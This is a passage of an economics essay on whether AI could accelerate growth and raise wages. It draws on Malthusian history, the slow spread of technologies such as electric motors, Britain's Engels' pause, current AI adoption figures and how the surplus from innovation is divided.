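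People may also choose to slow the loop. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company described how AI was speeding up its research. Local opposition affects the longer loops more, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

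### What the measurements show about each link

The best-measured link in the loop is AI's ability to do research tasks. In 2023, AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds. The best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. But their success is uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

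This is rapid progress, but research usually requires a series of tasks. If a project consisted of four tasks and an AI system had a 50% chance of completing each, it would finish only one project in 16 without help. The tasks that AI fails at could also become weak links, taking up a growing share of people's time as AI does the others.

At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The company sorted its work into 378 categories and weighted each by staff time, so the measure is more representative than scores on a few selected tasks. AI's judgement also seems to be improving. In a comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026,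 up from 50% for models released in 2025.

These figures come from a company that sells AI, but METR's independent tests show a similar trend. Chan and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests has recently doubled about every three months, even faster than the 131 days Tadepalli uses. They extrapolate that AI will complete tasks that take people several months by mid-2028. They also point out that success on tests doesn't always make people more productive at real work.

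The next link is how much AI speeds up the whole research process, and the evidence for it is much weaker. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times. Such estimates are unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't show that they made discoveries any faster.

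Cunningham and colleagues use the figure of four to test whether the software loop can already sustain itself. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, the loop sustains acceleration if each one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI's boost to research productivity went from none to fourfold over that period, each point added about 9%. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold boost.

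Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, the software loop was most likely too weak to sustain itself over that period. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point appears to be rising as AI takes over larger tasks. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes an r of 1. With an r of 1.5, the threshold would be about 10%, only slightly above the 9% estimate.

AI companies are already turning money into research labour, a step in the loop that used to depend on births. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for AI writing code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. AI labour also complicates the estimates of r, most of which measure research effort mainly by counting people. If AI now supplies much of that effort, the same rate of progress implies a lower r.

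To restart the loop through the whole economy, AI has to raise output enough to pay for its own expansion. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but they still get most of the money they spend from outside investors. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year.

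## How population growth used up the gains before 1800

Total output can grow faster without making anyone richer. In Kremer's Malthusian economy, growth speeds up because the gains from better technology support a larger population, which includes more inventors. If families had spent the extra income from a better plough on meat and clothing instead of children, the number of inventors would have stayed the same.

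If technology improves by 10%, the same number of people produce 10% more, so income per person rises by 10%. In Kremer's example, labour has an exponent of two-thirds in production, so each 1% increase in population lowers income per person by about a third of 1%. The population can therefore grow by 33% (1.1³ = 1.331), and total output with it, before income per person falls back to where it started.

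### How long the gains lasted

Children take time to grow up, so people benefit from a gain in income for a while. Economic historians measure how long the gain lasts by its half-life, the time it takes for half of it to disappear. For England before the Industrial Revolution, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (*When Did Growth Begin?*, 2021) estimate a half-life of 354 years if people always worked the same number of days a year, and 116 years if working days changed as other historians think they did. Deseau (*Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, 2023) studied many countries and most often found a half-life of around 120 years, though Spain's was under 50.

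Madsen, Robertson and Ye found that incomes returned to normal much faster in 17 European countries between 900 and 1870. According to VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, the gap between incomes and their normal level shrank by 2 to 3% a year, which implies a half-life of 23 to 35 years. Deseau points out that the study's data include figures interpolated from a mixture of historical sources. The next table shows how much of a 10% gain in income would remain under a fast, a middling and a slow estimate.

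| Half-life | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 120 years | 8.7% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| 354 years | 9.5% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 6.8% |

With a half-life of 120 years, the grandchildren of the first farmers to use a new plough would still have most of the gain.

If technology keeps improving, the population never quite catches up, and incomes stay above the level they would otherwise return to. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, the long-run gain in wages is

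logarithm of the gain = μ / (λ·γ)

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, λ is land's exponent, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their estimates of 0.49 for λ and 0.09 for γ, productivity growth of 3% a decade gives 0.68, so wages settle at about twice their level without progress. With growth of 6% a decade, they would settle at about four times that level. People in a Malthusian economy can therefore live above bare survival, but they stay better off only as long as technology keeps improving.

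### Wages after the Black Death

The Black Death reversed the usual process, because it killed people but left the land and the technology. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it cut England's population by 32%. Further plagues followed, and by 1450 the population was about half what it had been in 1300. In 1351 the Statute of Labourers capped wages at their pre-plague level, but wages rose strongly in the 1360s anyway. Between 1270 and 1440, the real daily wage of unskilled building workers rose by 161%. People seem to have worked fewer days, and allowing for this reduces the rise in yearly income to 70%.

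The population recovered after 1450 and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If technology had improved much in between, England could have supported the same number of people at a higher wage. The team concludes that productivity did not grow until about 1600. Its growth then averaged about 2% a decade until 1800, but the population grew too, and wages rose much less than productivity.

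The plague can also be used to check the 33% in the first example. The team estimates from the changes between the 1340s and the 1360s that each 1% fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 0.7%, roughly twice the effect in Kremer's example. At that rate, a 10% improvement in technology would support only about 15% more people at the old income. Population growth would still use up the gain, but it would add fewer inventors.

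England's record is good evidence that wages rose when the population fell, but weaker evidence that higher wages then made the population recover. The estimate behind the 354-year half-life is so imprecise that population growth may not have responded to income at all, although the estimate behind the 116-year figure rules that out. The plague also does not show that overcrowding causes mass death. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, doubts that the Black Death would have been much less lethal if Europe had had 10 or 15% fewer people. He thinks trade, travel and unfamiliar germs mattered more than hunger.

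### Technology, density and income across countries

Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 to test whether better technology usually went into larger populations, which one country's history can't show. They used the time since a region took up farming as a stand-in for its technology. In 1500, a country with a 1% longer history of farming had about 1.34% more people per square kilometre, but only 0.16% more income per person. A country with 1% more productive land had 0.58% more people per square kilometre and 0.04% more income per person.

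Ashraf and Galor had income figures for only 31 countries in 1500, so the effect on income could be as high as about 0.4%. That is still below the range of roughly 0.7 to 1.4% they found for population density in a sample of 147 countries. They found the same pattern when they scored societies directly on whether they had writing, metalwork, pottery, draught animals and vehicles. They used the number of wild species that people could domesticate to establish cause and effect for density, but they had too few income figures to do the same for income.

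The larger problem is where the income figures came from. Maddison's estimates for the year 1000 cover 27 countries and regions, and 26 of them are between $400 and $450 a year. In *A. Maddison*, a review of the book containing these estimates, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls the figures before 1820 "fictions". He says Maddison assumed a subsistence income of $400 for any society that seemed primitive enough. Clark calculates that $400 a year would buy 0.75 kg of bread a day, or about 1,500 calories, whereas foragers and shifting cultivators studied by anthropologists typically ate 2,340.

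If Maddison had set every income too low by the same proportion, the comparison between countries would be unaffected. But if he gave nearly all of them the same income, the comparison couldn't reveal an effect of technology on income even if there was one. Ashraf and Galor tried to correct for identical figures by giving less weight to the countries that had them. The estimated effect of technology on income stayed small, but reweighting can't recover differences that Maddison never recorded. They also note that his figures for 1500 vary much more.

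The population figures have a similar weakness. They come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows that most of those for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. For 35% of countries, the atlas has the population exactly doubling between the years 1 and 1000. Like others who estimate ancient populations, its compilers often relied on how many people they thought an economy could support. If they assigned larger populations to places with better farming, technology would predict population density in the data whether or not Malthus was right.

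Ashraf and Galor also divided some of the atlas's regions into modern countries by assuming equal density throughout each region. They did this for three-quarters of their countries in the Western Hemisphere. When Guinnane left out all the countries estimated this way, the effect on density remained statistically significant, but its size changed dramatically. The results fit Malthus's theory, but much of the data came from people who already had such a theory in mind, so England's wage records deserve more weight.

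### Skeletons and loaves of bread

Bones provide evidence that doesn't depend on income estimates, because people who eat badly as children grow up shorter. Clark collected typical heights for men in several societies.

| Men | Typical height |
|---|---|
| European skeletons, from the last foragers and the first farmers | 169 cm |
| Various societies up to the year 1000 | 166 cm |
| Foragers and shifting cultivators in modern times | 165 cm |
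| English, around 1820 | 168 cm |
| Indians, around 1820 | 162 cm |
| Richest societies today | 178 cm |

Englishmen around 1820 had the printing press, the windmill and the early steam engine, but they were no taller than Stone Age Europeans. Height depends on ancestry and disease as well as food, so a difference of a centimetre or two means little. The lack of any clear rise over thousands of years is more informative, especially given how much heights have risen since.

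These figures don't show whether farming itself harmed people's health, because the first row combines foragers with early farmers. It would be better to compare the last foragers and the first farmers of the same region. Nick Szabo, on his blog Unenumerated, asserts that farmers ended up working longer for less food than foragers had, but he gives no figures.

In theory, farming could have left people worse off even though it produced far more food. In Ashraf and Galor's model, long-run income per person is proportional to the cost of raising a child. Foragers who often move camp may find small children a heavy burden. If settling down made a child 10% cheaper to raise, the population would keep growing until income per person was 10% lower than before.

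Wages measured in bread also changed little. By Clark's figures, a day's unskilled work in England bought about 7 kg of bread in 1209. A farm labourer's daily wage bought 9 kg in the 1440s, but by then the plague had made workers scarce.

### Centuries of prosperity

Some societies nevertheless had long periods of rising income. Jack Goldstone calls them "efflorescences", and Bouscasse and colleagues list ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age among the examples. Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* reports newer estimates that put income in the Roman Empire at about $700 a person, well above Maddison's $400. England's output per person rose by 27% between 1250 and 1650, or only 0.06% a year, according to the essay *The Malthusian Trap*.

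Critics take such episodes as proof that the theory is wrong. Guthmann, in *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed*, argues from the growth of cities that premodern economies often advanced. But cities can grow without people getting richer. The share of England's population living in towns rose from 3.5% in 1550 to 20.3% in 1800, while Clark finds no increase in real wages over the same period.

DeLong (2026) answers Guthmann with a simulation of a Malthusian economy in which random events, such as plagues and good harvests, change the population. In one run, living standards rise for 500 years and then crash into a dark age. Bouscasse and colleagues' explanation relies less on chance. In their model, productivity growth of 3% a decade can double wages, which take centuries to fall back if that growth stops. So a golden age doesn't refute Malthus, but a theory that allows for 500 good years is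 little help in working out how any particular generation lived.

Historians object to treating Malthus's argument as a law partly for this reason. On ACOUP, Devereaux accepts that a population growing exponentially must eventually outrun a food supply that grows only linearly, but argues that this can take too long to matter. A new crop, better trade or more draught animals can give a society room to grow for centuries, and by then another invention, an invasion or a plague may have changed the limit again. World population never levelled off for long after farming began, which suggests that the limit kept rising before people reached it.

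He also points out that people can become better off without eating more. Two families might both live on 3,000 calories a person, one in a thatched mud hut with no pottery and the other in a plastered house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct. In a model that counts only food, they are equally well off. If tiles and pots don't lead people to have more children, population growth need not use up these gains. His examples include Roman workshops that made plain pottery on a large scale, and late medieval peasants, who in many cases seem to have owned more than Roman ones. Some of the new goods went only to the elite, but others reached ordinary people.

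### What the extra people made possible

Jason Crawford gives a different reply to Malthus in an essay for Roots of Progress. He argues that growth which did little for people at the time helped their descendants, because larger societies built up the knowledge, workshops, transport and institutions that prosperity later required.

His example is the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. The idea appears in English royal documents from 1636, and watermills had been doing heavier work for centuries. But threshing needs precise parts, and early machines bruised the grain or broke down. By about 1800, a single craftsman had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England. In the following decades, machine shops set up for steam engines could finally make reliable threshing machines in quantity, and railways could carry them to distant farms. An inventor in 1300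 would have had no machine tools, no newspapers to advertise in and no easy way to raise money.

Crawford is probably right that modern prosperity depended on this accumulation, and his view fits Kremer's fuller model, in which population growth eventually leads to rising incomes. But the benefits went to later generations and did not raise the wages of a labourer in 1300.

Whether he lived in a world that had already gained from progress also depends on how one values additional lives. In the first example, 133 people eventually live as well as 100 did before. If the total amount of well-being is what matters, and those lives are worth living, well-being has risen by a third. But if progress has to make people better off than they would otherwise have been, the 33 extra people don't count as a gain, because they would never have existed without the better technology. Even on the first view,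 if hunger and disease made many lives at that income worse than not living at all, adding more such lives was a loss.

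## How long an invention takes to raise wages

By 1800, British output was growing faster than the population, so population growth no longer used up the whole gain. Wages still rose very little for decades. A new technology can raise pay only after firms and households use it widely and the extra output reaches workers. Historians disagree about which of these steps held back British wages.

### Waiting for a technology to arrive

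In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 15 major technologies, from steamships to mobile phones, reached each of 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of the curve showing how its use grew. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives, so a curve that is still steep suggests it arrived recently. They dated the adoption of steam and motor merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method works badly where records are patchy or start late. In their 2008 draft, about a third of the estimates were unusable, mostly because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

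If one technology was invented ten years after another, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average, and this trend began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average adoption lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until a country adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
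| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lowest figures exaggerate the change. In data that end in 2023, the lag for a technology from 2009 can't exceed 14 years, and countries still waiting for it are left out of the average. The 4G data also count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Some fairly recent technologies, such as solar power and electric cars, have spread slowly. But the internet clearly reached most countries much sooner after its invention than the telephone did.

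These lags measure when a technology arrives, but a country can have a technology for decades without using it much. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling behind in how heavily they use them. According to Fink and colleagues, developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do, though mobile networks are an exception.

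### Electric motors in old factories

Rich countries can also take decades to get much out of an invention. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach a similar share, 78% in 1929.

The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Replacing these buildings while they still worked was unprofitable. *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* recounts that owners at first kept the shafts and replaced only the steam engine. Many then adopted "group drive", in which each electric motor turned a section of shafting that served several machines.

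The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called "unit drive". In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) explain that factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them. Firms could build light, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. Electricity from large regional power stations became much cheaper after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a chance to build new factories.

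American manufacturers increased their output per unit of labour and capital by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of increases below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few industries can't account for the change.

Workers' pay rose before this surge had run its course. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute this mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. With labour scarce, employers had to pay more and had a stronger reason to use workers efficiently. Slow adoption of a technology therefore need not mean a long delay before wages rise.

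#### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have generalised the electric motor's history into what they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major technology has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and write new software. Official statistics include the hours people spend on this but leave out much of what they create, because a better way of organising a factory isn't sold as a product.

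Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a day. It moves ten of them to a redesign project for two years. Output falls to 90 units a day while the firm still employs 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 10%. When the ten return and everyone uses the new design, the firm makes 120 units a day. On a graph, its productivity dips and then rises above its starting level, forming a J shape.

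The dip in productivity is partly a measurement error, because the firm was producing something valuable that nobody counted. But productivity also dips at a firm that spends two years installing useless software. Weak productivity after a new technology arrives is therefore compatible with large gains later, but it is not evidence that they will come.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) argued that Engels was largely right about the previous few decades. Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. Over the following 60 years, the real wage rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

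Allen's explanation begins with a shortage of capital, which includes machines, buildings and other equipment. In a simple example, 100 weavers have one loom each. A new method lets each weaver mind two looms, so 50 weavers can now run all 100. Weavers compete for those jobs, which holds down wages, and owners make more profit on each loom. The owners save part of the profit and buy more looms. Once there are 200, every weaver has work again, owners have to compete for weavers, and wages can rise along with output.

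In the real economy, much of the new capital went into housing and other structures for growing towns. Firms could not easily replace capital with labour, or labour with capital. Allen estimates that if wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2% more capital per worker. When inventions made workers more productive, the demand for capital therefore rose steeply, and so did its price. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% in the middle of the 19th.

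These profits paid for the machines. Household budgets from the time show that workers on average saved nothing, so savings came from capitalists and landlords. Allen estimated that

savings as a share of national income = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × rents' share

By his figures, profits were about 26% of national income in the 1790s and rents about 18%, which gives savings of 7.6%. In the 1850s, profits were about 47% and rents 8.5%, which gives savings of 10.4%. As capitalists grew richer, they financed faster investment. By about mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to keep pace with productivity.

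Allen built a model of the economy on these assumptions and set it to match how income was divided in 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he removed population growth from it, the pause disappeared, because savings could equip a smaller workforce without a large rise in profits. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly.

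### How large was the gap?

Both of Allen's main figures are disputed. Nicholas Crafts, whose research on British growth supplied part of the data, reports in a 2020 working paper that the method behind the 46% figure gives 39%. Newer data give 38%. The estimates for wages differ much more.

The 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's index. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), he also adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

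Using his own price index, Gregory Clark finds a much larger rise in real wages, and he argues that workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than owners did. Allen replies that some of Clark's price data are worse than Feinstein's, and that wages stop rising for a time even in Clark's series. He also thinks Clark overestimated national income in 1801 by relying on rents for new tenancies, which rose faster than other rents during wartime inflation. Overestimating income in 1801 makes later output growth look slower, and wage growth look better by comparison.

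Most estimates of annual income multiply a daily wage by a guess at how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead used payments to workers employed by the year, and found that the usual method underestimates incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
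| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |
| *Output per worker, for comparison* | *38–39%* |

Some of the rise in yearly income may have come from people working more days a year, which Humphries and Weisdorf call an "Industrious Revolution". A worker who earns 20% more by working 20% more days is still paid the same per day. Allen acknowledges that part of the increase in output per worker may also reflect extra days of work.

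#### Bread and cloth

Crafts kept the less optimistic wage data and changed the prices. Suppose a weaver makes twice as much cloth, but the price of cloth halves. His output is worth the same money, and his employer pays him the same wage. That wage buys twice as much cloth but no more bread. He may feel he has gained nothing from his higher productivity, yet his employer hasn't taken a larger share, and much of the gain has gone to people who buy cloth.

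Economists would say that his "product wage" (his pay divided by the price of what he makes) has doubled, while his "consumption wage" (his pay divided by the cost of what he buys) has barely changed. *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022), the published version of Crafts's working paper, finds that product wages grew about as fast as output per worker in the medium term. The working paper gives the underlying levels, with 1770 set at 100.

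| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 | 98 |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 | 110 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

Many of the gains went abroad. Britain exported cotton cloth and other goods whose prices were falling, and by 1840 a given quantity of exports bought 44% fewer imports than in 1801.

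The product wage is the right measure for calculating how income was divided. Using it, Crafts estimates that workers received 56% of national income in 1800 and 59% in 1840, whereas Allen's 2009 paper estimates that their share fell from 56% to 49%. Profits rose in both accounts, but in Crafts's they rose at the expense of landlords. Allen's later work supports Crafts on this point. Using tables from the period that show what each social class earned, Allen put the workers' share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

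The case that employers took most of the gains is therefore weak. But people live on what their wages buy, and wages measured that way still show the pause. Between 1790 and 1830, output per worker rose by about 20%, while consumption wages rose by less than 5%.

### Slow machines or low pay?

If the labour share barely fell, wages stagnated largely because productivity grew slowly. Crafts points out that even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. Most people worked in trades that the famous inventions had hardly changed.

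Steam power took especially long to raise productivity. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but by Crafts's estimate steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in many places. Steam's contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after the patent. In this account, British workers mostly had to wait for the technology to spread, as American manufacturers later did with electric motors.

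Other causes kept wages low. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen considers these events incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. That shows a pause could have happened without them, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed. Higher food prices did reduce what a wage could buy. Parliament also banned most union activity between 1799 and 1824, which weakened workers' bargaining power.

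Population growth probably mattered more. It rose from about 0.4% a year before 1770 to 1.1% over the next 50 years. Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate that before 1760 the economy could absorb population growth of only 0.4% a year without wages falling, but afterwards it could absorb 1.5%. They attribute most of the very slow wage growth to the surge in population, which they find would have been catastrophic for wages in an earlier century. In this sense the Industrial Revolution helped ordinary people before 1830 by preventing a large fall in their living standards, though they could hardly have noticed, since their pay barely changed.

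### Life in the new towns

Wages also don't measure living conditions. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, compared with a national average of about 41. A family that moved to a city for higher pay might therefore have been worse off.

Military records suggest that men born in the 1830s and 1840s grew up shorter than those born around 1820, though researchers disagree about the timing. Such records can mislead, because tall and healthy men may become less likely to enlist if civilian jobs begin to pay better. The figures for deaths don't have this problem, and they also fit Allen's account of a country short of capital that built its cities as cheaply as it could.

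Pay in particular trades could also move very differently from the average. Mechanical spinning made yarn plentiful, and at first the weekly pay of weavers using hand-operated looms rose, from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then took over their work, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers peaked at around 240,000 and fell to 43,000 by 1850. Meanwhile, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations grew from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, according to figures Crafts cites. Few weavers in their fifties could have moved into such jobs, though their grandchildren might benefit from them.

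Allen's comparison covers 60 years, or one and a half working lives if each lasts 40 years. In Crafts's data, the worst period is shorter, at about one working life. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would have seen the average wage rise by less than 5% by 1830, when they were 55. Consumption wages had nearly caught up with output by 1850, but many of the people who had worked through the pause had died by then.

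### How quickly people are taking up AI

AI reached users faster than any technology in the table of adoption lags. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. These users already had the phones, computers and internet connections they needed.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Adoption has probably grown since, but adoption alone is weak evidence of higher output. In the 2026 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

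One possible explanation is that many firms are still at the stage of group drive. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft the same reports for the same meetings may save an hour, but the firm gains little if those reports wait a week for approval. To gain more, the firm might have to drop some of the reports and reorganise the approvals. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian Lee Vinsel describes people fitting AI into their lives in "the most normal way imaginable".

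In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But even if AI designs drugs faster, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that adoption lags decades behind invention in uses where mistakes can endanger people.

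Kapoor and colleagues don't think society should simply accept these delays. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and whether regulators could work differently, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They think self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, so they cite resistance to them as an example of a harmful delay.

#### Could AI install itself?

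The best reply is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, so engineers had to learn how and then repeat the work at each site. A capable AI system could study how a firm operates, write the software that connects it to the firm's records, and teach the staff to use it. What it learned at one firm could be available to every other copy the same day. Existing firms might not need to change, because new ones could organise around AI from the start, much as the factories of the 1920s were designed around unit drive.

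Anthropic provides some evidence for this. During 2026, AI came to do about a quarter of its research and development work with little supervision. But an AI company has unusually good reasons to reorganise around AI, and most of its work already takes place on computers.

Some of Charles Jones's weak links would also remain even if AI systems could install themselves. An AI system might connect itself to a hospital's records within days, but the hospital could still wait months for a regulator's approval. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make the broader objection that even artificial general intelligence would not give us a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

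Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for hospitals, courts and other places where someone has to give permission or take responsibility, but weaker for work that a new company can do entirely online. If AI took as long to transform firms as electric motors took to transform American factories, a change that began with ChatGPT in 2022 would last until about 2067, when someone who was 25 at the start would be 70. The lags for recent digital technologies suggest a shorter wait, but they measure how long a technology took to arrive, not how long firms took to reorganise around it.

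Faster adoption would not guarantee faster wage growth. In Allen's model, British pay recovered because each new loom needed a weaver, so saving and investment eventually made workers scarce. American wages rose in the 1920s because workers were already scarce. If AI systems can do the work, a firm that buys more of them may not need to hire anyone, and investment could continue for decades without ending Engels' pause.

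## Who captures the gains from new technology

Capture occurs when an invention spreads widely and raises output, but inventors, owners, employers or rulers keep the gains and most people end up no better off. It differs from delay, when there isn't yet much to share, and from Malthusian population growth, when the gains feed extra people.

### How the surplus from one invention divides

Suppose a firm makes a million lamps a year at a cost of $10 each, including a normal return for its investors, and sells them at cost. A new process then cuts the cost to $6. The surplus, meaning the value the invention adds, is $4 million a year.

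At first, a patent keeps rivals out. The firm lowers its price to $9, raises its staff's pay by 50 cents per lamp and keeps $2.50 as profit. Later, a rival finds a way around the patent and takes half the market, and the price falls to $7.50. Once any firm can use the process, competition pushes the price down to $6.50, which just covers the cost and the higher pay.

| Who gains, in $ million a year | Patent in force | One rival | Full competition |
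|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing firm | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival firms | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Buyers | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The example leaves out the extra lamps that people would buy at a lower price. It also assumes that anyone who loses a job to the new process finds equally good work. If 80 people each end up earning $10,000 a year less, the total falls by $0.8 million.

Within firms, the better-paid staff seem to do best. Kline, Petkova and colleagues found in *Who Profits from Patents?* (2018) that workers at American firms get roughly 30 cents of every dollar that a successful patent application brings in. Most of that share goes to men and to workers in the top half of the firm's pay range, while starting pay hardly changes. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues found in *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (2018) that entrepreneurs in Finland get over 44% of the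 private return from an invention, blue-collar workers about 26% and the inventors only 8%.

Neither study measures buyers' gains. If a firm keeps 10% of an invention's total surplus and passes 30% of that on to its staff, the staff get 3% of the total. Most people work elsewhere, so an invention affects them mainly through prices and demand for their work.

### How much innovators keep

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the American economy kept about 2.2% of the surplus they created between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his working paper.

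If innovators kept most of the surplus, profits would rise with productivity and prices would fall relatively little. Nordhaus therefore looked for profits above the normal return to investment and risk, called "Schumpeterian profits" after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He estimated that innovators kept 7% of the surplus in the first year. That share then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and rivals copied or surpassed the invention, while the public continued to benefit.

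One can get from 7% to roughly 2.2% with a simple formula, if the invention saves the same amount every year:

lifetime share = first-year share × d / (d + e)

Here e is the yearly rate at which the innovator's share erodes, and d is the discount rate for later gains. With e at 20%, a d of about 9% gives 2.2%. The next table keeps d at 9% and varies the other two numbers.

| First-year share | Erosion per year | Lifetime share |
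|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |

Low corporate profits support the estimate. Over the four decades before Nordhaus wrote, the after-tax profits of non-financial corporations averaged 5.9% of their capital. That was close to their cost of capital, so innovation could account for little excess profit. But an average can hide enormous profits at a few firms. The 2.2% also covers all kinds of innovation, including advances that nobody can own, such as better weather forecasting, while a drug company with a strong patent keeps far more.

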